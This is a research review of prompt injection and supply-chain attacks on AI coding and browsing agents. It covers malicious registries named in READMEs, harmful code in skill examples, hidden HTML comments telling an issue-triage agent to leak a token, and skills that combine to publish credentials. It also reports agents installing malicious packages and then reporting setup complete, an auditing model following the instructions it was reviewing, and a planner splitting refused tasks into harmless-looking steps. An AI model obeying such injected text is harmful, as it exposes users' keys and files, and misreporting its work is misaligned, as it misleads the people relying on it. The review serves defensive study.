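When the answer is many steps away, a browsing agent has to keep opening pages to do what the user asked. In *WebTrap*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) built simulated websites and folders in which they could vary the number of steps between the starting page and the answer to the user's question. They mainly tested DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model. On a simulated version of GitLab, a site for hosting code, their attack succeeded 67% of the time on long routes, 58% on medium ones and 50% on short ones. A simpler attack that inserted a single piece of text succeeded 58% of the time on long routes, 25% on medium ones and 29% on short ones.

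Success was highest on the longest routes, whereas Kao and colleagues' results would suggest a decline. The percentages are consistent with 24 tests for each route length, which would mean that the main attack succeeded in only two more tests on long routes than on medium ones, and two more on medium than on short. The two studies also varied different things. Kao and colleagues moved the instruction further from the starting file, while Liu and colleagues lengthened the user's own task and could place text at up to three points along the way. A longer route gave Liu and colleagues' attack more chances to work, although it would also give a monitor more chances to detect it.

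Liu and colleagues suggest that agents build up a kind of momentum. In the folder tests, they gave the model a record of its steps so far and asked whether it was on the right path. The deeper the record went, the more likely the model was to continue in the same direction, and the worse it became at confirming a correct path. But it became better at recognizing a wrong path, which they attribute to file names that grew more distinctive near the target. These results therefore support a tendency to continue more than a general decline in judgment.

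Browsing agents don't follow every link an attacker offers. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) compared malicious instructions attached to buttons with ones attached to hyperlinks. Of 948 successful attacks, 735 came through buttons and 213 through links. Buttons also worked better in a controlled comparison on a simulated email site, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell for 66% of the buttons but 9% of the links. The benchmark did not vary link depth, but its results suggest that a link alone does little to persuade an agent, and that documentation links may be more dangerous because an agent setting up a project already has a reason to open them.

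Coding agents now also start from bug reports. Vaughan (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench*, describes a July 2026 benchmark from Concordia University for agents asked by a user to fix a reported problem. Such an agent reads the report and its comments, then any linked PDFs and websites, before changing the code. The researchers built 696 malicious variants from six real reports. Placing the same instruction in the report and in a linked PDF would test the agents' scrutiny more cleanly than comparing websites with README files.

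### Checking names but not sources

Bagmar and Saraf studied a later point in the chain, when an agent has read a project's documentation and is about to install the packages it names. They designed twelve scenarios in which an ordinary-looking Python project contained something that would help an attacker, such as a misspelled package name or an unfamiliar registry. They asked agents to set up each project and did not mention security. They tested nine pairings of a model with a harness, using seven models and four harnesses: Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot CLI, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Cursor.

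An attack counted as caught only if the agent avoided or reported it before installing anything, because a package can run code during installation. Adding up the results for all nine pairings gives these totals for most of the scenarios:

| What was wrong | Runs in which the agent caught it |
|---|---|
| An obviously misspelled package name | 268 of 270 |
| Swapped letters in a project's dependency file | 270 of 270 |
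| A plausible variant of a name, such as a missing hyphen | 217 of 270 |
| An extra registry offering a higher version of a familiar package | 55 of 90 |
| An untrusted registry on the same computer | 17 of 90 |
| An untrusted registry at an outside web address | 30 of 90 |
| An untrusted registry named inside a list of packages | 25 of 90 |
| A build file that redirects installation to another registry | 30 of 90 |
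| A version with a publicly known security flaw | 0 of 270 |
| An error message recommending an unrelated package | 90 of 90 |

Agents were good at noticing a wrong package name but poor at noticing that a package came from the wrong source. Bagmar and Saraf suspect that the models' training data explains this. Security warnings often list misspelled names, while the setting that adds another registry is routine in company projects and only occasionally malicious. An attacker who controls the documentation can keep every name correct and change only where the packages come from, and most of these agents would install them.

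Some agents missed the registry named in a list of packages because they passed the file to the installer without reading it. The installer then used that registry. Agents that read the list line by line were more likely to notice the registry.

Results varied widely between pairings, which the totals don't show. Three of the nine pairings caught the registry at an outside address in all ten runs, and the other six never did. Bagmar and Saraf therefore compared harnesses using the same model and project. Claude Opus 4.8 caught the registry on the local computer in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. The advantage was reversed for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the outside registry, which it caught in none of 10 runs in Claude Code and all 10 in Copilot CLI.

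Bagmar and Saraf attribute Claude Code's success to its pause for approval before running a command, and Copilot CLI's to the security guidance in its built-in instructions. Both explanations are plausible, but the harnesses also differ in other ways. The comparison shows that the harness can determine the outcome, but not which feature is responsible. Test results for a model in one harness may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves in another.

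In a successful run, Opus checked the package from the local registry before installing it, by downloading and unpacking it, and found code that searched for passwords and access keys. In a failed run, Sonnet installed the same package and reported that setup was complete.

Models often had the necessary knowledge and didn't use it. Sonnet installed that package in all ten runs of a follow-up test, then identified it as malicious all ten times when the user casually asked for a security review. Telling agents in advance to check sources also helped, but a warning improved only the kind of checking it mentioned. With three OpenAI models in Codex, detection of the registry hidden in a list of packages rose from zero to 93% as the instructions became more specific. The same instructions didn't improve detection of versions with known flaws, but an instruction to check versions raised Sonnet's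 detection of one such version from 2 of 10 runs to 10 of 10.

The project's code was written to fail with an error message recommending a package that neither its README nor its dependency file mentioned. Every pairing refused to install it. In the transcripts, agents noticed that the recommendation came from inside the program and that the project already contained the supposedly missing module. They were considering where an instruction came from and whether it made sense, which the same agents seldom did for a registry named in the README.

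Bagmar and Saraf also wrote a pre-install check, a program of about 400 lines that intercepts installation commands in Claude Code before they run. It compares package names with known ones, looks for untrusted sources and consults a public database of security flaws. It blocked 10 of the 11 scenarios they tested. It missed the error message, because the recommended package is real and nothing about it looks wrong out of context. The name and source checks wrongly flagged five of the 1,000 most downloaded Python packages.

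The program was tested on attacks it was designed to catch, so a new attack might be more likely to get past it. It also doesn't cover every way of installing a package. Its advantage is that it applies the same checks however the agent came to run the command, even if the agent found the installation instruction four links from the user's request.

### Harmful code presented as an example

Bagmar and Saraf's agents were following installation steps. In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied documents that don't tell the agent to do anything harmful. They put malicious code in the worked examples and configuration templates of skills. An agent that uses such a skill may copy the example into its own program and then run the program. The harness then receives a command that the agent wrote, with no link to the skill's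 author.

The study used a model to generate a set of 1,070 skills from 81 handwritten ones, then tested the full set in eight pairings of models and harnesses. The attack got past the agents' defenses in 11.6% to 33.5% of cases, while explicit malicious instructions never succeeded under strong defenses.

This comparison makes the difference look larger than it was. The higher figures include cases where the agent wrote the harmful code but never ran it, and Qu and colleagues tried the explicit instructions in only one pairing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. There, the agent ran the malicious examples in 25 of 1,070 cases, or 2.3%, and never carried out the explicit instructions. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but an agent with good defenses still ran very few of the examples.

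For some other pairings, the published figures are probably too low because Qu and colleagues counted runs that crashed or timed out as failed attacks. With GPT-5.4 in Codex, 61% of runs ended this way, and excluding them raises the success rate from 11.6% to about 30%. For MiniMax-M2.5 in the open-source harness OpenHands, the rate rises from 27% to 76%. These corrected rates aren't dependable estimates, since the excluded runs may have differed from the others, but 33.5% is not an upper limit either.

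The harness also affected how often models ran the malicious examples. GLM-4.7, another Chinese model, ran 2.4% of them in Claude Code and 27.1% in OpenHands, which relied on the model's own training for protection. Sonnet's rate rose from 2.3% to 10.7%. Qu and colleagues argue that a well-trained model makes the harness's defenses nearly redundant, because only five of the attacks that Sonnet refused in Claude Code ran in OpenHands. But the harness did help against other attacks. Most of the additional cases in OpenHands must have been attacks that Sonnet had not refused in Claude Code, where it had probably often written the code without running it.

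### Why agents comply

There are four common explanations for why agents follow instructions they reach through a link: the text fits the task, the agent loses track of where the text came from, the agent extends its trust in the first file to the next, and training rewards models for following documentation. These explanations can all be true, but they suggest different remedies.

The best-supported influence on whether agents follow an instruction is how well it fits their task, because some of the comparisons hold the model and harness constant. Sonnet ran some harmful examples but no explicit harmful instructions. Among Qu and colleagues' attacks, it ran 3.1% of those that resembled ordinary changes to packages or settings and 1.4% of the rest. In Kao and colleagues' tests, the agent rarely emailed the private file at any depth, although it readily uploaded the same file. Emailing a file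 is unusual when installing software, but the model may also have learned to be wary of email in general.

How well an instruction fits the task can't fully explain whether agents follow it. Advice to install a missing package fits the task of setting up a project very well, yet every agent in Bagmar and Saraf's study refused it when it came from an error message. This is also evidence against the idea that models lose track of origin altogether, because the agents noticed the source of the advice and treated it as a reason for suspicion. However, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the source, because the advice also contradicted the project's own files, whereas the README that named an untrusted registry contradicted nothing.

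Stating the origin more clearly may help. After Qu and colleagues reported their attack to the developers of OpenHands, the developers added a warning that content from a repository is untrusted. The agent then refused all three attacks that had previously succeeded. Three cases are very few, though, and because the warning combined a statement of origin with an instruction to be suspicious, we can't tell which made the difference.

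The idea that agents trust a file because another file refers to it comes mostly from observing their behavior. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, tested agents on 300 desktop tasks in which the user's request was harmless but carrying it out could cause harm. In 13 of the tasks, a project contained a malicious setup script or similar code. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus both read the project's README and ran the scripts it named without ever opening them first. But when a suspicious script arrived on its own as an email attachment, Opus read it and identified the danger.

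Agents seem to have relied on a well-written README instead of inspecting the setup script. But the README wasn't the only difference between the two situations. Running a setup script is a normal part of installing a project, while running an email attachment is not, so how well the instruction fit the task could explain the contrast equally well. Vouching would predict the possible increase at one or two links in Kao and colleagues' results, but it doesn't by itself explain the later decline.

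Ding and colleagues also found that when the Claude models refused a task, they almost always did so at the first step. This would affect linked content whether or not anything vouched for it, because an agent can only reach that content later. The tasks may explain some of this pattern, since a danger visible on the first screen is likely to cause a refusal there. Still, it suggests that an agent's judgment of the user's request may be its only check on everything it reads afterwards.

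Agents can also carry out harmful tasks because they don't know what the tasks are for. Some systems use one model to plan the work and another to carry out each part. Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused when working alone but that went ahead when it worked under a planner. The attacks succeeded in 27.9% of these tasks when they gave Sonnet the original requests again, and in 79.1% when they gave it the planner's list of smaller steps instead. Each step looked harmless without its purpose. A harness that sends a second model to read linked pages and act on them could create the same problem.

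None of these studies varied how a model was trained, so the claim that training rewards models for following documentation remains a reasonable guess. Training evidently matters in some way, since MiniMax-M2.5 running in Claude Code executed 13.3% of Qu and colleagues' malicious examples, more than five times as many as Sonnet. But the two models differ in many respects, and the comparison doesn't show that a habit of following documentation caused the gap.

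Newer models may well do better, though not in every case. Kao and colleagues' agent used a model that was already a year old when they published, so their attack success rates probably overstate how often a current model would obey the same instructions. Bagmar and Saraf tested the most recent models in this group of studies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which newer releases have since overtaken. Opus 4.8 was far better than the smaller Claude models at catching untrusted registries in Claude Code, but GPT-5.5 missed nearly all of them in Codex.

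A better experiment would place the same instruction at several link depths, in text that fits the task equally well, and record whether the agent opened that text. Repeating this with and without a clear label of origin, and with and without a recommendation from the previous file, would separate three of the four explanations. Testing the fourth, the effect of training, would require two versions of a model that differ only in how their developers rewarded them for following documentation.

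## Why reviewers and scanners miss secondary files

Agents often act on harmful instructions they reach through a link, so it matters whether an auditor has looked at the linked material first. An auditor is a person, program or model that checks a package or page before an agent uses it. Auditors can miss an attack in a secondary file because they never open the file, read it less carefully, or receive different content than the agent does. These problems need different solutions, since telling auditors to read more carefully doesn't help with files they never open.

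### The cost of opening everything

Suppose every page has ten links, each to a different page, and no two pages share a link. Checking the starting page and everything within two links of it means reading 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 pages, which would take a person about nine hours at five minutes a page. Going one link further raises the total to 1,111 pages and about 93 hours. Real pages share many of their links, so there are usually fewer distinct pages, but the number still grows quickly with each step.

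If the agent follows one link from each page, it reaches depth 3 on the fourth page. The auditor has to check all 1,111 pages because nobody knows in advance which links the agent will choose, and the choice may depend on what the user asks for. An auditor who stops at depth 2 will have checked the first three pages the agent reads but not the fourth. Any of the pages may also change after the check.

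People skip even files that would take only minutes to read, as event-stream's users did for more than six weeks, so the effort of reviewing can't be the whole explanation.

### Files that arrive with other changes

Projects that use coding agents often keep instructions for them in files such as SKILL.md or AGENTS.md. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied how people review changes to these files. They collected 2,870 pull requests (changes proposed for review before a project accepts them) from 2,246 popular GitHub repositories.

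About 72% of the pull requests received no substantive review of the instruction file. In 721 of them, nobody but the author left a meaningful comment. In another 949, or 44% of all the pull requests that got a review, reviewers commented on other parts of the change but not on the instruction file.

The instruction file was usually a secondary file in these pull requests. In 69% of them the author also changed other files, typically four, and most often program code. Yang and colleagues suggest that reviewers concentrated on the code. This seems likely, especially because tests and other automated tools can catch many mistakes in code but can't check whether advice to an agent is true or safe.

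The 72% figure could be too high or too low. A reviewer may read a file, find nothing wrong and leave no comment, which would make the true share of unread files lower. The true share could also be higher, because Yang and colleagues included only pull requests with at least one comment from someone other than the author, even if it was just an automated notice. This excludes changes that drew no such comments, which are the least likely to have been read carefully.

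### Less attention for later files

GitHub and most other review tools list changed files alphabetically. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether a file's place in the list affects what reviewers find. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short Java files. The first and last files each contained a planted bug. For about half of the participants, the researchers swapped these two files.

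One of the two bugs was a missing check for a particular value. When it was in the first file, 34 of 56 reviewers (61%) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it was in the last file. Reviewers also found the other bug more often when it was in the first file (52% against 43%), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1.

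Most participants didn't notice the effect. About three quarters said a bug's position had not influenced their chance of finding it. The experiment may understate how much attention falls in practice, because the researchers excluded people who left no remarks and finished in under ten minutes.

Fregnan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 219,476 pull requests from real projects. Files that appeared later in a pull request received fewer comments, even after accounting for how many lines changed and how many people commented. Test files had roughly half the odds of receiving any comment, whatever their position. The xz attacker hid most of a backdoor in test data, a part of the project that reviewers tend to pass over.

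It is less clear how much harm this does. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) checked which files changed in 330,343 pull requests later had to be included in a bug fix. The share rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for files in thirtieth. The increase is small, and position may not have caused it. The lists are alphabetical, so files near the end may be of a different kind.

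The number of files in a pull request was more strongly associated with attention. Each extra file reduced a given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%. If that rate holds, adding ten files cuts the odds by about 60%. Comments are a poor measure of protection, though. Files that received them were slightly more likely to need a bug fix later, perhaps because reviewers recognized the difficult files but missed some of their problems.

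These studies concern accidental bugs in files that reviewers could reach by scrolling. Even when the first bug was in the last file, more than a third of Fregnan and colleagues' participants found it. Reviewers have to take an extra action to open a linked page, and they will miss anything in a file they never open. For material several links away, unopened files are therefore probably a bigger problem than careless reading.

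### Reading for another purpose

Kao and colleagues tested whether people notice a malicious instruction in a file they have opened. They recruited 15 people from a European university, mostly graduate students in technical subjects, and gave each of them three README files containing instructions to leak private data. None of the participants identified an instruction as suspicious. In 24 of the 45 reviews they made no comment about the instruction, in 18 they complained only about grammar or awkward wording, and in the other three they expressed only vague unease.

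Kao and colleagues asked the participants to suggest changes that would make the README clearer or more complete. They chose this task because a warning about security would have made people more suspicious than usual. The result shows how easily people overlook such instructions when they aren't looking for them, and a security reviewer would probably do better. With only 15 participants, the true detection rate for this task could be as high as about one in five. The study didn't test linked files.

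What models detect also depends heavily on what they are asked to look for. Sonnet recognized Bagmar and Saraf's malicious package only after the user requested a security review.

Yang and colleagues had three AI coding tools review instruction files with access to the full repository. In 446 of the pull requests, human reviewers had raised 1,912 concerns that the researchers judged valid. The tools raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of these concerns, and lack of access to files can't explain why they missed the rest.

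Most of the concerns were about such things as missing information or unnecessary rules, and only 38 were about security, so the low figures don't mean the tools would miss 96% of attacks. No tool flagged more than one of the security concerns, but 38 is a small sample. Two people reviewing the same file wouldn't raise all the same concerns either, so ordinary disagreement must account for part of the gap.

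In several cases, a tool followed the instructions in the file it was supposed to assess, which is more worrying for security. Coding agents routinely load such files as guidance for their own work, so a model that audits an instruction file may be open to the same manipulation as the agent it is meant to protect.

### What automated checks leave unopened

Kao and colleagues also tested six models as detectors, using a simple prompt that asked whether "the README file" was safe. GPT-4o flagged 90% of the READMEs that contained a malicious instruction, but only 30% of those that linked to one. The share fell from 90% to 10% for OpenAI's o3, and from 80% to 10% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other three models flagged at most 30% in either case.

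This may show only that the models never received the linked content, not that they pay less attention to it. The prompt mentions just the README, and Kao and colleagues don't report giving the detectors the linked page. A model that receives a README with an ordinary-looking link has little reason to call the README unsafe. The 0.3 for GPT-4o might then be a response to the link itself or the words around it, since the model flagged none of the harmless READMEs.

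The fix depends on which explanation is right. If the detectors never received the linked page, a developer could send them every page the agent opens. If they received it and still missed the instruction, the detectors would need better prompts or models. Kao and colleagues could have told these apart by giving the detectors the linked page on its own. They also don't report how many files they used for this test. Every result is a multiple of 0.1, so there may have been only ten of each type, although even then the drops for GPT-4o and o3 would be too large to be due to chance.

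Scanners that look for fixed patterns did no better overall. The ones that flagged most of the malicious READMEs also flagged 70% to 90% of the harmless ones, because ordinary installation instructions are full of commands, file paths and addresses.

*MMSKILLRISK* (September 2026) gives clearer evidence that unopened files are a problem. This benchmark tests attacks that use the pictures in a skill, such as a screenshot showing which button to press. The researchers made 36 altered versions of 28 harmless skills, in which a picture contained a harmful instruction presented as part of what the skill teaches. SKILL.md included directions for when the agent should look at the picture, but no harmful instruction.

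Five public skill scanners, run with their default settings, flagged between 2.8% and 11.1% of the altered packages and between 3.6% and 14.3% of the original, harmless ones. Each scanner flagged the same number of packages in both sets, between one and four, so the rates for the altered packages are lower only because there were more of them. The researchers compared the alerts by hand and found that most concerned material already in the harmless version, so the scanners apparently detected almost none of the alterations.

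The researchers' explanation is that such scanners mainly examine text and code. The agents, however, did open the pictures. Across nine pairings of a model with a harness, they attempted the harmful action in 43.1% of cases when the content was in a picture, compared with 26.7% when it was written out in SKILL.md. The rate for pictures ranged from 12.0% to 81.5%, so some agents were much better protected than others, though the scanners provided none of that protection.

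### Text that only the agent receives

An auditor can read all of the right file carefully and still miss an attack that the agent receives. This happened with xz, whose release archive differed from its public repository. It can also happen with a single GitHub page. People write issues and comments there in Markdown, which can include HTML comments, notes in the source that GitHub never displays. An agent usually receives the source, so it can read notes that an auditor viewing the page can't see.

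In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text of this kind. In one attack from July 2026, the maintainers of Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, would have seen an ordinary bug report. The report's source also contained a comment addressed to the agent that checks new reports for duplicates, telling it to copy an access token to a place where a later step could reveal it.

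Such attacks are rare. Nakibly and Babo found 43, or about one in 3.3 million items, plus four more in README files. More than half targeted agents that maintainers use to sort issues, review changes or run automated builds. About one in five named the targeted agent's actual tools or output fields, so those attackers had evidently studied the project first.

Flagging everything that people can't see would produce far too many alerts. Even after the researchers filtered out markers left by common tools, 4.9 million items contained hidden text, and only 2,281 of them, about one in 2,100, addressed an AI. Most of those were harmless. Two thirds contained hidden notes that projects used to coordinate their own agents, a practice that grew fivefold in four months. Searching for suspicious phrases also worked badly. In a one-month trial, 116 of the 123 items it flagged were false alarms, many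 of them from people discussing attacks or testing defenses.

It is easier to give the auditor and the agent the same text. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. No model carried out any after the researchers removed the HTML comments. But removing all comments would also disable the notes that projects leave for their own agents. A project that relies on such notes could instead show its reviewers the source, though they would have more to read.

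### Why so many known attacks are in SKILL.md

One study of confirmed malicious skills suggests that attackers mostly don't use secondary files, even though these seem to be good hiding places. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 98,380 skills from two public registries and confirmed 157 as malicious. These contained 632 "vulnerabilities", the paper's term for separate instances of a harmful technique. Of those, 532 (84.2%) were in SKILL.md, 8.5% were in scripts, and 7.3% were in settings files and other sources.

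Attackers had good reasons to use the main file. Agents open a skill's other files only when they need them, so they may never read an instruction in a secondary file. Attackers also had little need to hide, because neither registry vetted the skills it listed. Only 15 of the 157 malicious skills disguised their code.

The researchers' method may also have favored the main file. They first searched for suspicious patterns in SKILL.md and the bundled scripts, and had a language model look for harmful instructions in SKILL.md alone. Only skills that this search flagged went on to be run in isolation and examined by hand. A skill whose only harmful instructions were in a reference file would have been much less likely to be flagged.

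The figures also depend heavily on one publisher, which produced 85 of the malicious skills from one template, each imitating a different brand. Those skills contained 370 of the 632 vulnerabilities. But this publisher alone can't explain why most of the vulnerabilities were in SKILL.md. Even if all 370 were there, at least 162 of the other 262 (62%) must have been too.

A vulnerability can also be in a different place from the harmful code. The most common technique, with 159 instances, was to download a program from elsewhere and run it. If the instruction to do this is in SKILL.md, the vulnerability presumably counts as being in the main file, even though the program is on someone else's server. Some of the 84.2% may therefore be references to harmful content further down the chain of links.

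Liu and colleagues found a skill that was a nearly exact copy of a legitimate skill for editing presentations. The attacker had added three lines to a 484-line document, telling the agent to run a bundled backup script. The script uploaded the user's file to an outside server. A reviewer who read only the main file would have seen an instruction to make a backup, which sounds like good practice.

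The image benchmark also shows how much a harmful secondary file can depend on the main one. When the researchers restored the original SKILL.md but left the harmful pictures in place, attack success with the model Kimi K3 fell from 38.0% to 7.4% in one harness and from 17.6% to 1.9% in another. The agent still had access to the pictures, but the main file no longer included instructions to treat them as part of the procedure.

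The 84.2% is probably so high both because attackers favor the main file and because the study was better at finding attacks there. SKILL.md is still the best place for an auditor to start, because an attack in a secondary file usually works better if the main file directs the agent to it. But the auditor then has to open everything the main file refers to, since a reference to a harmful script can look exactly like a reference to a useful one.

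### Reading instructions and scripts together

The presentation skill is hard to judge from either file alone. The instruction looks routine, and plenty of legitimate scripts upload files. An auditor has to connect the two to see that the agent will send the user's own presentation to a stranger.

*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built to make such connections. The paper's main example appears to be the same skill. The scanner treats a skill's instructions and scripts as parts of one program. A language model first translates each step of the instructions into simple operations from a fixed list, such as reading a file, running a command or sending data. The scanner then combines these operations with the scripts' code and works out how data moves between them.

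For each piece of data, the scanner tracks whether it came from a trusted source, how sensitive it is and what it could be used to do. Fixed rules then identify dangerous combinations, such as a private file reaching an outside address. The model helps interpret the instructions but doesn't decide whether the skill is malicious. In a test on 400 steps from real skills, between 92.5% and 94.5% of the translations met all the researchers' criteria, depending on the model.

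Zhao and colleagues compared their scanner with seven others on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills. Averaged over five models, it caught 95.2% of the malicious skills, and 80.2% of its alarms were correct. The F1 score, which combines these two measures, averaged 86.9%, compared with 82.9% for the next-best scanner and less than 75% for the rest. The average hides a large difference between models:

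| Model used by the scanner | F1 score, new scanner | F1 score, next-best scanner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86.2% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.6% | 86.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.8% | 86.1% |

Nearly all of the newer scanner's four-point advantage comes from its results with GPT-OSS-120B. With the other four models, the two scanners were within about one point, and the older one was slightly ahead with GPT-5.4. The newer scanner's main benefits are that it works about equally well with every model and uses roughly a quarter as many tokens as its closest rival.

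The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of reading the files together, because the scanners differ in many other ways. The next-best scanner also detected the presentation skill, although its report included some irrelevant evidence. Two scanners that used fixed rules without a language model classified the skill as harmless because their rules couldn't connect the instruction to the script. This is the most direct evidence that connecting the files matters, but it comes from a single skill.

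Another limitation of the test set is that at least some of its malicious skills came from an earlier published collection, so someone had already found those attacks. Scanners may score higher on such a set than on attacks no one has found yet.

Results from a real registry give a better idea of what an auditor could expect. Zhao and colleagues ran their scanner on 66,157 skills from the registry ClawHub, and it flagged 2,473. After running the flagged skills and reviewing them by hand, the researchers confirmed 627 as malicious, or about a quarter. The share was 80% in the test, mainly because malicious skills made up half of the test set and are much rarer in a registry. Some of the unconfirmed skills may also have been malicious without showing it during these checks.

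Even so, the scanner reduced the number of skills that needed a closer look by 96%, which makes human review far more practical. Two publishers published 88% of the confirmed cases, so checking a publisher's other skills after the first discovery would also have found many of them.

The scanner examines a package before anyone installs it. In the earlier example of a charting skill, it could analyze SKILL.md and other files in the package, but not the vendor's page or the software that the page recommends. The scanner used an average of about 59,000 tokens per skill in the test, and following links would use many more. If a typical web page contains 5,000 tokens, reading 1,111 pages would take 5.6 million, or about 95 times as many. A scanner that checks one package at a time also can't detect what the package might do alongside others a user has installed.

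## When safe parts combine into an unsafe chain

Two skills can each pass a careful review and still do harm when an agent uses both. Gandhi and colleagues call this a composite vulnerability, a security weakness caused by the interaction of two or more skills that are each harmless or nearly harmless alone.

In one example, an agent has two skills by different authors. A backup skill copies the user's login keys and cloud credentials into an archive in a shared cache folder. A debugging skill prepares reports for technical support by uploading recent files from the same folder to a public text-sharing site, because its author assumed the folder would contain only diagnostic files. An attacker who controls a web page that the agent reads can get the agent to make a backup and then a support report, which publishes the credentials. The attacker doesn't need to change either skill. The same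 leak could happen by accident if a user made a backup shortly before asking for help with a fault.

A reviewer who looked at either skill alone would find little to object to, because people need backups of their keys and a support report has to leave the computer. The debugging skill is dangerous only on a computer where something else puts secrets in that folder, and its author can't know which computers those are. By approving both skills, the user agreed to a backup and a support report, but not to publishing the backup.

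The problem predates AI agents. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites McCullough's proof that two computer systems can each keep secret inputs from affecting public outputs but lose that property when connected. It also cites Spera's more recent proof that agents may reach a forbidden ability together even if none can reach it alone. These proofs show that unsafe combinations can exist, but not how common they are.

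### Tracing a path between skills

Gandhi and colleagues' scanner looks for such combinations without running anything. It collects what each skill reads, writes and calls, then builds a graph with an arrow from one skill to another wherever the first can affect the second. An arrow can mean that one skill writes a file the other reads, sets an environment variable (a named setting that programs can share) the other reads, or calls the other by name.

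The scanner also labels each skill by what it can do, such as read sensitive data, take in untrusted content, run commands or send data out. When two skills share a file, it traces the file's contents through the receiving skill's code. It checks whether that skill runs them as a program, inserts them into a command, treats them as instructions or uses them as a web address.

Seven rules then search the graph for dangerous patterns, including paths of up to six arrows. One rule looks for a path from a skill that reads sensitive data to one that sends data out, so it would match the backup and debugging skills. Another starts from untrusted content and looks for a later skill that acts on it.

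Names alone can't reveal every connection, because the agent itself often carries text from one skill to the next. Further checks therefore look for skills that choose a target for another skill to act on, or make a judgment that another skill relies on. A language model can also propose connections. Finally, a model reviews each suspected chain and must quote lines from the skills' files showing that every step passes something on and that the result exceeds what the user authorized.

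### A high score and a low count

Gandhi and colleagues tested the scanner on SCR-Bench, a benchmark from *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026). The benchmark covers three ways skills can cause harm together. In capability flow, one skill finds a target and another acts on it. In trust transfer, a harmless-looking security or review skill comes before a chance to install something harmful. In authorization confusion, earlier context may change which actions the agent treats as needing approval.

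The test used 668 risky sets of skills and 657 harmless ones. The scanner caught 665 of the risky sets and wrongly flagged nine harmless ones, for an F1 score of 0.991. A language model that simply read each set as a whole caught 657 of the risky sets but also flagged 362 harmless ones, so recognizing harmless sets was apparently the harder task.

The scanner also relied heavily on the language model. In a separate comparison on 485 of the sets, the scanner caught 54.7% of the risky ones without any arrows proposed by a model, and raised no false alarms. With the model's arrows, it caught 99.2% but also flagged 7.0% of the harmless sets. The final review reduced false alarms to 2.4% and detection to 95.4%.

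The scanner found far less in real skills. Gandhi and colleagues took 1,587 skills from the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories that contain skills, and tested each one as if a user were adding it to all the others. After three outside analysts reviewed the results, only two composite vulnerabilities remained, involving four skills.

One vulnerability pairs a skill that searches the agent's past conversations with a skill that posts to Slack, a workplace messaging service. If the agent once read a GitHub issue containing a stranger's instruction, the first skill can retrieve that instruction and cause the agent to post private information through the second. In tests, GPT-5.2-Codex followed the instruction in 2 of 12 runs and reported the attack to the user in the other 10, while the Chinese model GLM-5 followed it in 7 of 12. The other vulnerability pairs a news-feed monitor with a diagnostic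 skill that holds an access token. An item in the feed caused the agent to send the token to the attacker in 5 of 12 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex and 6 of 12 with GLM-5.

The conversation and Slack skills share no file or variable, and neither names the other, so name matching found no connection between them. A language model proposed the directed link that led to the discovery.

The same scan also found 41 distinct vulnerabilities inside single skills, about 20 for every composite one. None of those skills appeared to be malicious. An auditor with limited time would probably find more problems in popular repositories by reading skills one at a time. But nobody has a full list of the composite vulnerabilities in these repositories, so we don't know how many the scanner missed. Its high detection rate on SCR-Bench may not carry over, since researchers built the benchmark's risky pairs to fit three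 known patterns.

### Why other counts are so much higher

Two other studies, both using skills from the registry ClawHub, found many more unsafe combinations. In *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched 13,598 skills that had passed the registry's security review and found 612 dangerous chains. Wang and colleagues examined 651 skills they had classified as safe and flagged 22.25% of all possible pairs. They checked a sample of the flagged pairs by hand, judged about 18% of them to be real risks, and so estimated that about 4% of all pairs are risky.

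The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of skills, so the counts are easier to compare as rates. Li and colleagues' rates are approximate because a chain can contain more than two skills.

| Study | Skills | Possible pairs | Unsafe combinations | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | 1,587 | 1.26 million | 2 | 1 in 629,000 |
| Li and colleagues, all skills | 13,598 | 92.4 million | 612 | 1 in 151,000 |
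| Li and colleagues, popular skills | 1,062 | 563,000 | 13 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Wang and colleagues, estimate after human review | 651 | 212,000 | 8,600 | 1 in 25 |

The highest rate is about 25,000 times the lowest, mostly because the studies counted different things. Wang and colleagues flagged a pair of skills if their combined abilities matched a forbidden pattern, such as one skill that can read files and another that can use the network. They flagged the pair even if data had no route between the two. Most of the flagged pairs matched the file-and-network pattern, and of the 20 such pairs they reviewed, only 2 were real risks.

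Many agents can read files and use the network before the user installs any skills, so adding a pair of skills with those abilities may add little danger. This is supported by an experiment in which Wang and colleagues asked six models to download and run a program, varying only which skills were installed. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, and in 11 of 18 with a pair that the study had flagged for this danger.

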